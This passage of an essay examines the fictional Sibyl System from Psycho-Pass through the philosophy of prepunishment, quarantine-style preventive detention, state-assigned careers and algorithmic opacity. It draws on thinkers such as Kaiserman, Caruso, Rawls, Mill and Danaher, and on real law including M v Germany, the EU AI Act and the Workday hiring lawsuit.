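The comparison is clever, but it depends on Ben knowing that the offence will happen. Ben also lets it happen, whereas Sibyl locks people up to prevent the crime, which changes the argument.

### What a perfect forecast would have to say

If Sibyl confines Kagari and he therefore never kills anyone, then it was never true that he would kill. At most, it was true that he would have killed if Sibyl had left him alone. Because Sibyl acts on what it reads, even a perfect scanner in the story could perfectly predict only what people would do if left alone.

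New's argument therefore helps Sibyl much less than it first seems to. Algy is punished for an offence he really commits, but Kagari is innocent in the plainest sense, since he would be punished for an offence that never happens. Kaiserman concludes that preventive detention isn't punishment at all, because there is no crime to punish. According to Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, New himself accepted that a retributivist could reasonably object to punishing people for crimes that the punishment prevents.

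A retributivist could still say that people deserve punishment for what they *would* do. Two men may have the same murderous character, and only luck may decide which of them meets a victim, so perhaps they deserve the same treatment. But a child of five has had almost no part in forming his character. Condemning the young on a forecast has an old legal precedent. Deuteronomy orders death for a "stubborn and rebellious son", and the rabbis of the Mishnah, the early code of Jewish law, explained that the court judges him by how he will end up, so that he dies innocent rather than guilty. Some later rabbis held that no court had ever carried out this law or ever would.

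Kaiserman thinks that punishing a baby for its future crimes would be repugnant because the baby cannot understand what the punishment is for. The timing is not the problem, since it would be just as repugnant, for the same reason, to punish an old person whose mind has failed and who has no memory of the crime. Kagari at five could not understand what a punishment was for either, so his case would be unfair even if New were right about Algy.

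A conditional forecast also reopens Smilansky's window, the chance for a person to turn back before the crime. If locking a man up can stop him from killing, something milder might stop him too. When Akane talks to Chika Shimazu, the hostage, Shimazu's reading falls. It can be true both that she will attack unless someone calms her down and that she will attack unless someone shoots her. Even with a perfect scanner, an officer would have to choose between calming her and shooting her.

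The forecast might also come true because of what the state does with it. Kaiserman imagines that Jim locks up Rosie for an assault she has not yet committed, which makes her so angry that she assaults him when she gets out. If Jim could foresee the assault only because he already knew he would punish her, he had no real decision left to make. If an oracle told him about the assault without mentioning its cause, Kaiserman thinks the case is tragic but not absurd. The case of Okura, the kidnapper in the first episode, is uncomfortably similar to Rosie's. Sibyl could get every such forecast right while causing many of the crimes it predicted.

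### If the forecast is 90% sure

Suppose that Sibyl flags ten people and nine would go on to kill. (No real tool comes near this accuracy in predicting serious violence.) The chance to refrain matters for the tenth, because he would have taken it. Nobody can tell which of the ten he is, so Sibyl must either give all ten the chance or deny it to a man who would not have killed. New's argument doesn't cover this case, because he required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

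Courts do convict people on imperfect evidence, however. Kaiserman describes a murder that only Alan or Beatrice could have committed. A court can't convict Alan if the only evidence is that men committed 95% of past murders. But it can convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time, even though the statistic makes his guilt more probable. The philosopher Roy Sorensen explained the difference by saying that the crime must help to cause the verdict. An eyewitness speaks up because of what she saw, whereas the statistics would be the same whoever the killer was. A crime that hasn't happened yet can't cause anything, so on Sorensen's view no verdict can come before it.

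Kaiserman thinks this rule is too strict. A witness may testify that, the day before the killing, the accused said she was going to kill. The killing did not cause that testimony, but the accused's intention caused both the killing and the testimony, and a court would be right to consider it. Evidence about a future crime can share a cause with the crime in the same way, as when Algy tells Ben his plans.

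This distinction also applies to the Crime Coefficient. Its reading is like the accused's announcement if the scanner detects an actual intention to kill, but like the statistic about men if it only detects the kind of stress that usually comes before violence. The series suggests it is mostly like the statistic, because the scanner responds to terror, grief and anger in people who intend no violence. It also flagged Kagari at five, when he had no intention to kill.

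Greene points out that real police already act before harm is done. In one of his examples, detectives hear from a man's friends that he is plotting to murder his ex-wife. They follow him and arrest him as he approaches her house with a gun, and he goes to jail for attempted murder. Greene thinks this can be equivalent to the arrests in "The Minority Report", since in both cases the state punishes a man for what he would have done.

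American law, however, usually requires more than a forecast. For attempted murder, the Model Penal Code, which many states draw on, requires an intention to kill and a "substantial step" towards killing, such as lying in wait for the victim. A person who sincerely gives up the plan has a defence. Greene suggests these rules may just be a standard way of proving what the person would have done. Even so, they keep Smilansky's window open. Unlike a latent criminal, a person can avoid the charge by not taking the step, and can still turn back after taking it.

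### Whether the threat would deter anyone

In an earlier paper, *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, Greene argues that New's proposal would be harmful even if, as many people think, the main purpose of punishment is to deter others from crime. He imagines a company that lets its employees collect their own pay from a vault on Fridays. Every Monday, it fires anyone who is reliably predicted to steal that week. An employee who reaches the vault on Friday knows that she was not fired on Monday and can no longer be fired for stealing that week, so the threat gives her no reason to be honest.

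The predictor foresees this on Monday and fires her. The same happens to everyone who would be honest only out of fear of being caught, a group Greene calls the grudgingly compliant. Under ordinary law they never commit the crime, but a state that replaced ordinary punishment with prediction would jail them in huge numbers.

Kaiserman defends a mixed system that punishes in advance only those whom it could not punish later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman who might one day commit murder sees a 50% chance that the police could convict her afterwards, a 20% chance that they could do so only beforehand, and a 30% chance that they could never do it. Her risk of punishment is 50% under ordinary law and 70% under the mixed system. If she reaches the moment of the murder unpunished, she can rule out that the police could convict her only beforehand, so her risk is 50 ÷ (50 + 30), or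 62.5%, which is still higher than under ordinary law. Kaiserman admits that the state could achieve this second increase just by sending a letter to everyone it won't be able to punish later. His case for deterrence therefore rests on the 70% risk, which matters to people who are still far from committing a crime, and to parents and teachers who might steer them away from it.

Greene's employee can save her job only by becoming someone who would not steal, or by making sure she never enters the vault. Citizens under Sibyl face a similar threat. They watch their Hues and go to therapy because they need to *be* harmless, and deciding to obey the law does not help a man with a bad reading. Greene suggests borrowing a rule from the law of attempts, so that predictions count only after a substantial step such as buying a gun. People who fear their own temper could then stay safe by not buying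 one.

### Quarantine instead of punishment

Since a welfare ministry runs the police, a defender of Sibyl could argue that it does not punish people at all. The defender could compare its detentions to quarantine, in which health authorities confine carriers of a dangerous disease who have done nothing wrong.

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso base their theory of criminal justice on a comparison with quarantine. They doubt that anybody has the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer for what they did. In *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, Caruso notes that many carriers of a disease are not to blame for having it, but we still think the state may sometimes quarantine them, because people have a right to protect themselves and others from harm. He argues that, for similar reasons, the state may detain dangerous criminals even if they deserve no punishment.

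Caruso is writing about criminals, but a doctor can isolate a disease carrier who hasn't infected anyone. The reasoning therefore seems to extend to a latent criminal who has never hurt anyone, which makes it a better defence of Sibyl than New's. It requires only a real danger, not guilt or a crime, and a perfectly accurate prediction would show that the danger is real.

*Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019) considers several reasons for thinking that locking up dangerous people is always worse than quarantine in some respect, and finds that they hold only in some cases. Calling a man dangerous can make him more so, but quarantine can also infect a healthy person by housing him with the sick. Detention and a diagnosis of HIV both carry a stigma. The chapter concerns offenders who have served all the punishment they deserve, a narrower group than the people Sibyl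 detains. It also leaves open that detention may *usually* be worse, and Sibyl has these faults in a severe form. Aparisi-França notes that being confronted by the police makes a citizen much more likely to become a latent criminal.

The comparison also has a price for anyone who uses it to defend Sibyl. Caruso attaches strict limits to detention:

- The state must use the least restrictive measure that keeps others safe. Minor dangers may justify no more than monitoring.
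- It must try to rehabilitate the people it detains, as a hospital tries to cure its patients.
- If someone can never safely leave, the state may not make their life any more miserable than safety requires.
- It must work on the causes of crime, such as poverty, abuse and homelessness, so that it rarely has to detain anyone.

American quarantine law has some similar limits, according to the American Constitution Society (2014). The state must show that the particular person is a risk, not just that he has tuberculosis. It must also show that he won't accept treatment voluntarily.

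Smilansky thinks these limits would make the whole approach unworkable. He argues in *Hard Determinism and Punishment* that if detainees deserve no hardship, justice requires the state to compensate them by making confinement as pleasant as possible. He calls the result "funishment", which would be enormously expensive and would hardly discourage anyone from crime. Caruso asks for less, ruling out only misery beyond what safety requires, but much of what Sibyl does fails even this more modest standard.

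### Which limits Sibyl breaks

Sibyl does offer therapy, and people whose readings are only starting to worsen can often stay free while they have it. This resembles good public health, but the way Sibyl handles people whose Crime Coefficients have reached 100 does not.

The city's scanners already read everyone continuously, so Sibyl could leave most latent criminals at liberty and send an officer when a reading showed immediate danger. This surveillance removes the main excuse for confinement, which is that nobody can watch a dangerous person all the time. The case against confinement is even clearer for Kagari, who was flagged at five. A doctor who knew that a five-year-old would become infectious at 25 would have 20 years to look for a cure and no reason to lock him up in the meantime.

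The duty of care is not met either. At the nuclear-waste centre in *Crime and Punishment*, the therapy does keep readings low, but it serves the managers rather than the patients. A hospital that sedated people in order to work them to death could not justify confining them as a form of quarantine.

Killing people whose Crime Coefficient reaches 300 is the clearest breach of the rule of least restriction. The right of self-defence that Caruso relies on can justify killing an attacker if nothing less will stop him, but a Dominator never checks whether a stun would be enough. A stun often would be, and Sibyl can keep the weapon in Paralyzer mode, as it does for Akane. Under that rule, every lethal shot at someone a stun could have stopped is unjustified, however accurate the reading.

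Perfect accuracy weakens the case for killing. Police sometimes kill because they don't know what a suspect will do next. Officers with a flawless forecast would know when the attack was coming and whom it would threaten, so they could arrive early, bring more people and use less force.

Killing also ends any chance of treatment or change. In *First Inspector*, Azusawa, who worships Sibyl, asks Shindo to carry out its order to kill him. Shindo refuses on the grounds that nobody may take away a person's right to atone, as Siddiqui recounts. Azusawa is a murderer, and the case for sparing someone who has done nothing must be at least as strong.

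Chief Kasei kills Kagari to keep a secret, not because of a forecast, so the killing has no public-health defence.

### Where real law draws the line

Real legal systems detain people for what they might do. Most of the argument in court is about how specific the danger must be and what confinement must be like.

The leading European case is *M v Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in December 2009. A German court had convicted the applicant of attempted murder and robbery in 1986 and sentenced him to five years in prison, followed by preventive detention because it considered him dangerous. At the time, the law capped a first period of preventive detention at ten years. Parliament abolished the cap in 1998, and the German courts kept him in detention after his ten years ran out in 2001.

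The Strasbourg judges found two violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. First, the man's extra detention breached his right to liberty because it no longer followed from his 1986 conviction. Germany argued that it was preventing further offences, which the Convention sometimes allows, but the judges held that the offences it feared were not specific enough as to place, time or victims. Second, they held that the detention was really a penalty, partly because he was held in an ordinary prison under nearly the same conditions as convicts. Germany had therefore broken the rule against increasing a penalty after the crime.

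The Strasbourg court did not forbid preventive detention as such. In 2011 Germany's Constitutional Court required the state to make it clearly different from prison and to centre it on therapy. In *Ilnseher v Germany* (2018), the Strasbourg court accepted the detention of a murderer with a mental disorder in a new centre that offered treatment. In *S., V. and A. v Denmark* (2018), it also allowed Danish police to hold football fans for several hours to stop an imminent fight. A reading of 110 on a city street doesn't meet the standard in either line of cases, because it doesn't identify a victim, place or time, and Sibyl doesn't require a previous conviction.

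Japan's law is closer to Sibyl in its medical language. In 2001 a man with a history of psychiatric treatment killed eight children at a school in Osaka. In 2003 parliament passed a law on people who commit serious offences, such as killing, arson or robbery, while insane or with greatly reduced mental capacity. When prosecutors drop such a case, or a court doesn't send the person to prison, a judge and a psychiatrist decide together whether to order treatment in hospital or in the community. A court must review each hospital stay every six months, but the law sets no maximum length.

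Under the original bill, the test was whether the person was likely to offend again. Psychiatrists and lawyers objected that nobody could reliably answer this, and legislators changed the test to whether the person needs treatment in order to return to society without repeating the act. Japan considered a test much like the Crime Coefficient and moved away from it. The law also applies only after somebody has committed a serious act. A separate mental health law does allow the authorities to hospitalise a person who has committed no offence, if at least two designated psychiatrists agree that the person is likely to harm themselves or others because of a mental disorder. The psychiatrists must examine the person and are looking for a treatable illness.

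Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble ties the ban to the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they actually do.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban exempts systems that help a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective facts linked to that crime. It also doesn't cover predictions about places or goods, such as a customs tool that uses known smuggling routes to find drugs. Tools that combine profiling with other evidence to assess the risk of reoffending generally count as high-risk under the Act, so police may use them under stricter rules.

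Kagari's classification would be a clear breach, since it was not based on facts about any crime. Okura is a harder case because he has already kidnapped a woman by the time the officers find him. They could argue that the scan only supports a suspicion they already hold on other grounds.

Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies that break the ban up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the most likely users of crime prediction are police forces, and each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. No fine for breaking this part of the Act is widely known.

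## What is lost when the system chooses a person's work?

Most people under Sibyl never reach a Crime Coefficient of 100, but their scans still affect their education, work and chances of promotion, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki. In the second episode, "Those Capable", Akane's friend Yuki recites a motto that whoever is capable of a job does it, and that this is "the grace bestowed upon mankind by Sibyl".

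According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Akane Tsunemori*, Akane received an A ranking for 13 ministries and agencies and six companies, and Yuki slightly envies her. As quoted in Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Those Capable*, Akane says she picked the Public Safety Bureau because she was the only one of more than 500 students to get an A for it. She thought there must be something there that only she could do, and hoped the job would show her why she had been born.

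### How far Sibyl gives orders

Accounts of the series differ on whether Sibyl assigns people particular jobs. In an essay from the arts centre Mediamatic, Sibyl decides every citizen's career path. *Mindless happiness*, Cervelli's study of the first season as a utopia gone wrong, describes a policy of assigned jobs that ends competition and guarantees full employment. Bracher's *The price of peace and the illusion of freedom* gives a more exact account, in which people take an aptitude exam and may do only the jobs it finds suitable for them, choosing among these if there are several.

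Bracher's version fits the episodes best. Akane's rankings work like a set of job offers, and nobody makes her accept the Bureau's. A commenter on Random Curiosity guessed that Sibyl left her free to ignore its advice because it had calculated that she wouldn't. Even if that is right, she could still have joined one of the six companies.

Sibyl controls work mainly by refusing permission, and a person's freedom depends on how many jobs remain open to them. Akane has 19 employers to choose from, and her friends tease her for having a choice they lacked. Kagari lost his prospects at five, and the demolitions career of Kitazawa, the bomber, stalled.

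Musicians need Sibyl's approval to work. Yayoi Kunizuka had it, but her Psycho-Pass reading worsened as she got more deeply involved in music, and the state confined her (Nakamura, 2017, *Emancipation in postmodernity*). Her lover, Rina Takizaki, sang in a band that had no approval. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Rina Takizaki*, Kogami, then an Inspector, got Yayoi out temporarily to help with a case. She found Rina among the rebels, aimed a Dominator at her and pulled the trigger. The gun didn't fire because Yayoi was not a registered user, but the incident led her to join the Bureau.

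According to Random Curiosity, Yayoi had the right mind for an Enforcer, so Sibyl's judgement of her aptitude may have been correct. But the job was her only way out of confinement. By the third season she seems to have lost her latent criminal status and become a journalist, although Anime News Network's reviewer suspected that journalism was a cover for spying.

In the same season, Karina Komiya comes closest to having a life arranged entirely by Sibyl. According to Anime News Network, the system chose her when she was young and planned each step of her rise from child star to pop idol to candidate for governor.

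### The case for being told

Akane has more choice than her friends and worries more about it. When she tells Kagari over dinner that she isn't sure of her purpose, he gets angry at her. The Mary Sue remarks that having options is "probably the greatest luxury in this world". Kagari says Sibyl tells people which way of living will make them happiest, and Bracher admits that this sounds appealing in times of confusion.

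Choice burdens real job-seekers in a similar way. In a study published in 2006, Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz followed university students looking for their first jobs. Those who tried hardest to find the best possible job got starting salaries about 20% higher than the others, but felt worse about the search and the outcome. According to the entertainment site CBR, employers under Sibyl can see people's aptitude scores, which makes finding work easier.

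The argument from wasted talent is stronger. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) found that American children with parents in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median. Differences in early maths scores explained less than a third of the gap. Many children who could have invented something were apparently never exposed to the work.

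Testing everybody can help with this. A large Florida school district used to rely on parents and teachers to nominate children for its gifted programme. David Card and Laura Giuliano reported in 2016 that when the district began screening every child, the share of disadvantaged pupils placed in the programme rose by 180%, with no change in the entry standard. A universal test also leaves less room for patronage, since a child doesn't need a well-placed relative to be noticed.

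But the Florida schools only let more children in. The gain came from testing everyone and making offers, and a state could do both without forbidding anyone to try something else. Forbidding people to do a job needs its own justification. That justification is obvious for surgeons and pilots, whose incompetence can kill people and who already need licences in most countries, but it is hard to see one for guitarists.

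### Plato's metals

Sibyl's motto is very close to an idea in Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates designs a just city where each citizen does the one kind of work that suits their nature. To make people accept this, the rulers tell them a myth that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Like Sibyl, this city doesn't let parents pass on their rank, so a golden child of bronze parents moves up and a bronze child of golden parents moves down.

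Plato is more careful than Sibyl because his city chooses its rulers by watching the candidates for years, through hard work, fear and temptation, instead of scanning them. He is also less ambitious, since he thinks a carpenter and a cobbler can swap trades without great harm and that only moving between the three classes would ruin the city. Sibyl judges people for particular trades as well, down to who may play in a band.

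Socrates says the aim of his city is the happiness of the city as a whole, even if no single group is as happy as it could be. Kagari describes Sibyl as offering each person the happiest life available to them. That is a much larger claim, and it requires testing what people will enjoy as well as what they do well.

### Would a perfect test answer the objections?

Three liberal philosophers would object to Sibyl even if it could predict exactly how well anyone would do any job. They would object for different reasons, and perfect prediction would affect their arguments differently.

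John Rawls's argument is about who should choose a person's work. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he counts free choice of occupation among the essentials of a just constitution, because citizens have an interest in working out, and revising, their own idea of a good life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argues that people who are unfairly shut out of a position can complain even if the arrangement makes them better off, because they lose the fulfilment of doing skilled work with devotion. Even if a perfect test showed that Yayoi is a better detective than guitarist, it couldn't settle how much being good at her job should matter to her. Rawls lets employers pick the best applicant, so he would not object to using the test to fill a scarce post. He would object to a state that bars Yayoi from performing where someone wants to hear her.

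In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defends "experiments of living", partly because people find out what suits them by trying things. Many students today use university to try a subject and change their minds, but Sibyl has abolished universities, according to Cervelli. A perfect test would remove most of the need for such experiments, although it could hardly rate anyone for an occupation that doesn't exist yet.

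Mill also thought that judgement, like a muscle, grows only with use, and this part of his argument still holds. Kogami describes what happens without practice when he tells Akane about his years of shooting whomever the gun told him to. He says it was easier to accept the logic, and eventually "I didn't even think about it anymore".

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill argued that there is no point in forbidding women to do what they cannot do, since competition will keep them out anyway. A perfect test strengthens that argument, because if Sibyl really knew that someone would fail as a musician, it could tell her so and let her try.

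In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagines a man stuck in a pit with enough food, who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. Raz thinks the man isn't autonomous, even though he makes choices all day, because autonomy requires a varied range of worthwhile options as well as freedom from coercion and manipulation.

Akane's 19 employers probably give her an adequate range, since Raz doesn't require every option to be open. Yayoi, who must choose between a cell and the police, is much closer to Raz's man in the pit. A perfect test wouldn't give her more options, but Sibyl could meet this part of the objection by offering everyone several good jobs. It would still coerce people if it punished them for taking other jobs.

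### How well anyone can predict job performance

Psychologists have spent about a century trying to predict job performance. They usually measure how well a method works by the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens (2022) re-estimated the correlations for the main methods. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, had the highest, at 0.42. Cognitive ability tests had a correlation of 0.31, well below the 0.51 that researchers had quoted since 1998.

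The older estimates were higher because researchers had adjusted them upwards. Employers see the later performance only of the people they hire, which can make a test look weaker than it is. Sackett and his colleagues argued that earlier work had made large adjustments even in studies of existing employees, whom employers had often not chosen with the test. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth disputed this in 2023, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. But in 2024 Sackett and another group of colleagues pooled only studies from this century and got just 0.22 for cognitive tests.

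A correlation is easier to picture as the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants will do the job better. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, that chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation.

| Method | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Cognitive test (2022 estimate) | 0.31 | 60% |
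| Cognitive test (2024 estimate) | 0.22 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

If an applicant does better in a structured interview than 84% of the others, our best guess is that she will do the job better than about 66% of them, but there is roughly a one in three chance that she will be below average. An employer who hires hundreds of people gains a lot from odds like these, but they are a poor basis for permanently barring one person from the job.

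Predicting whether people will like their work is harder still. Kevin Hoff and colleagues (2020) combined over 100 studies and found a correlation of only 0.19 between how well a job matches people's interests and how satisfied they are with it.

A recent experiment suggests that better instruments could improve on this, and Sibyl has the best one imaginable. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. But how well someone works also depends on their manager and colleagues, which no scan of the applicant can show. Forecasts of crime had the same limit.

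A system that hires only people who resemble past successes also stops learning about everyone else. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this on applications to a large American company. A program that learned from past hiring chose candidates who were more likely to be hired, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. Another program, which deliberately gave some chances to types of applicants it knew little about, chose better candidates than the company's recruiters did and a more diverse group, so Mill's case for experiments applies to employers too.

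### When every employer uses the same test

Akane's friends can't go to a different employer for a second opinion, because every employer sees Sibyl's scores. Suppose any one employer has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If five employers judge her independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 3%, but it rises to 50% if they all use the same test. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers who share one algorithm can end up with worse staff overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

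Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, an American software company, raises this problem in practice. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He argues that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

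Workday replies that its customers make the hiring decisions, which again raises the question of orders and recommendations. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the case go ahead, reasoning that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers because its software allegedly takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its tools were used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

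The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or helps decide promotions and dismissals as high-risk. Its makers will have to check their data for bias, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027.

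Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited most systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education. The ban would clearly cover Sibyl's scans of students and employees unless they fell under the exception for medical and safety purposes, which the welfare ministry that runs Sibyl would certainly try to use. The Act does not limit how many employers may rely on the same tool.

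## Does it matter that nobody can see how Sibyl judges?

Derek Mobley doesn't know why Workday's software kept rejecting his job applications, but he could sue the company and ask a judge to make it show how the software works. By contrast, a bus driver in Sibyl's Tokyo might pass a street scanner a week after his brother's funeral and score 120. Officers would stun him, and he would wake up in an institution as a latent criminal. If he asked why, nobody there could tell him more than his score.

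### What the driver cannot find out

He may be asking why he got his score, such as whether grief raised it. He may also be asking how Sibyl turns any scan into a number, or who is judging him. In the first season, different people know different parts of the answer.

| | The driver | Police officers | Akane, after "Where Justice Lies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why he scored 120 | No | No, they see only the number | No |
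| How Sibyl turns scans into scores | Very roughly | Very roughly | Very roughly |
| Who is judging him | He thinks it is a machine | Nearly all think it is a machine | She knows about the brains |

Akane, Makishima, Choe Gu-sung and Kagari all learn the secret that Sibyl is made up of human brains, but none of them could tell the driver why he scored 120. Apparently only Sibyl could explain his score.

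Sibyl could reveal any of these things without revealing the others. It could publish the name of everyone whose brain is in Nona Tower and refuse to explain any scores. It could also tell the driver what raised his reading without mentioning the brains. Hiding the brains may wrong the whole public, as the next section discusses, but the driver could object to an unexplained reading even if Sibyl were the machine he thinks it is.

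### Danaher's argument against rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher separates two worries about government by algorithm. The first, hiddenness, is that officials collect and use people's data covertly and without their consent, which is mainly a privacy concern. The second, opacity, is that people cannot follow the reasoning from the data to the decision, which Danaher thinks threatens the government's legitimacy, or right to rule. Sibyl's scanners stand openly in the street and everyone knows what they are for, so the driver's complaint is mostly about opacity.

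Danaher models his argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund's argument starts from the assumptions that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and that in any society some people are better than the rest at finding those outcomes. If good outcomes make a government legitimate, it seems to follow that these people should hold most of the power.

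Estlund rejects that conclusion. He thinks a government must be able to justify its procedures in terms the people living under them can understand. Experts may fail to do this, sometimes because they know more than they can put into words.

A government might favour algorithms for the same reason that it might favour experts, because they seem to get better results. Danaher thinks they are even more likely to be opaque, and he argues as follows:

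1. Legitimate procedures for making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a program stores each item wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers understand that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything unless the program directs them. Danaher fears that public administration could gradually become like this through a series of sensible improvements.

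A critic of the first premise could say that the driver already understands enough, since he knows that Sibyl looks for dangerous people and that the streets are safe. Danaher replies that a state that uses force on people treats them as equals only if they can examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions. They don't need every detail, but the driver would need more than the verdict that he is dangerous, perhaps a list of the signs that counted most against him.

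Another critic could say that the people who design the algorithms are the real rulers. Danaher answers that the designers may lose track of how their own systems work, and that even if they don't, rule by designers is just epistocracy again. This describes Sibyl well, because a small group of people who claim to be unusually fit to judge governs its citizens, although the citizens think an algorithm governs them. Estlund's objection applies directly to that group.

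### Could anyone keep people involved?

Danaher doesn't want to abolish these systems, because he thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and algorithms can catch tax evaders whom overworked officials miss. Carefully designed algorithms might also be less biased than officials. He therefore considers several ways of keeping both the algorithms and public involvement, but doubts that any would be enough alone.

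The most obvious remedy is to have a human review the decisions. But a reviewer can't usefully check reasoning that no human can follow, and if only specialists can follow it, citizens and courts have to take their word for it. Another option is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants. This might help non-specialists keep up with the experts, but Danaher thinks some systems would be too complex for even the cleverest human to follow.

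Citizens could also film the authorities, a practice its advocates call "sousveillance", or watching from below. The driver could then prove how the officers treated him, but his footage wouldn't show how Sibyl arrived at the 120.

Alternatively, everyone could have a personal AI assistant to interpret official algorithms. Most people would have to trust whoever built the assistant, and they might end up obeying it instead of understanding anything. Danaher's example was chess, where the strongest players at the time were teams of a human and a computer. Top human players could be a handicap on these teams because they second-guessed the computer. (Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little.)

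Finally, Danaher imagines people merging their minds with the machines, an idea he calls fanciful. Sibyl's members have done roughly this, which lets them take part in its judgments. But Sibyl offers this only to people it cannot judge, so the driver will never have that option.

Danaher thinks the best hope is a legal right to human review, combined with some form of enhancement so that ordinary people could use that right. He is not optimistic that the enhancement will come in time.

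### Is opacity wrong in itself?

Most motorists don't know how their city times its traffic lights, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the lights illegitimate. Danaher therefore needs to explain why the same ignorance would make Sibyl's scanner illegitimate but not the lights.

Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity undermines a government only because it leads to violations of the government's duties and the public's rights. On this view, the driver has to say how the secrecy harmed him, and he can point to several harms. He had no chance to mention the funeral, can't show that Sibyl made a mistake, and doesn't know what would have to change before he could go home.

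Volkov adds that these duties do not seem to bind algorithms in the way they bind human rulers. An official who refuses to give the driver a reason wrongs him, but a program may be no more able to owe him a reason than a thermostat is. Volkov concludes that the standards we use to judge human governments apply to algorithms with less force, so critics of algocracy need new arguments. He does not conclude that rule by algorithm is legitimate.

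Volkov's twist would matter most in a state with no human rulers. It does little to help Sibyl, whose members are people and can owe the driver a reason as much as any judge can. It also does little to help existing governments, because people choose the algorithms and decide how to use them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats public agencies, and private firms that make decisions about people's rights, as agents of the public. These agents set the criteria and manage the errors, while the public usually sees only the results. A council that buys a program to assess benefit claims therefore still has its duties to the claimants.

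His first step is more persuasive, but he may underrate what people lose when they can't see how they are judged. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that they are being governed legitimately. He calls this the publicity requirement, and it obliges those in power to explain how they decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy, not just a technical quirk.

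Suppose Sibyl was right that the driver was about to hurt someone, and treated him exactly as a fair court would have. If he got everything else he was owed, Volkov's view seems to leave him without a complaint. On Lazar's view he still has one, because neither he nor his neighbours could tell this careful Sibyl from one that locks up harmless people.

Lazar's point seems right, and Volkov could accept much of it by treating the ability to check its rulers as one of the public's rights. That would also explain the traffic lights, since anyone can see whether they work and nobody goes to prison because of how a city times them.

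### Secrecy, expertise and method

How to answer the driver depends on why he can't see the reasoning. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three sources of opacity in algorithms, each of which needs a different remedy.

- **Secrecy.** A company hides its program from competitors, or a state hides one so that people can't cheat it. The remedy is disclosure, at least to an independent auditor.
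- **Lack of expertise.** The program is public, but most people can't read code. They need education, or experts who work for them.
- **The nature of the method.** A machine-learning program adjusts a huge number of numerical weights until its answers fit the data. The result may not correspond to any line of reasoning that a person would recognise, even an expert with full access. One of Burrell's examples was a program that reads handwritten digits without looking for loops and strokes as a person might.

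Sibyl is an extreme case of secrecy, since Chief Kasei kills to protect the secret. A defender could say that people would cheat if they knew how the scoring worked. Danaher mentions that governments give this reason, but that the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale found no credible evidence for it when writing about credit scores. In the story, secrecy doesn't prevent cheating, because Makishima's helmets work even though their wearers know nothing about the calculation. Telling the driver that grief raised his score would also do little to help him plan a murder.

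Even if somebody published Sibyl's method, few people could assess it, because the universities are gone and criminal profiling puts the profiler's own score at risk.

It is less clear whether the method itself is beyond human understanding. A network of linked brains could be as hard to follow as any machine-learning program. But Sibyl can talk, and in "Where Justice Lies" it tells Akane why it wants Makishima alive, so it could probably say something about a score of 120. Its explanations might be unreliable, since people are often wrong about why they made a snap judgment, but it gives the driver none, so most of its opacity seems to be a choice.

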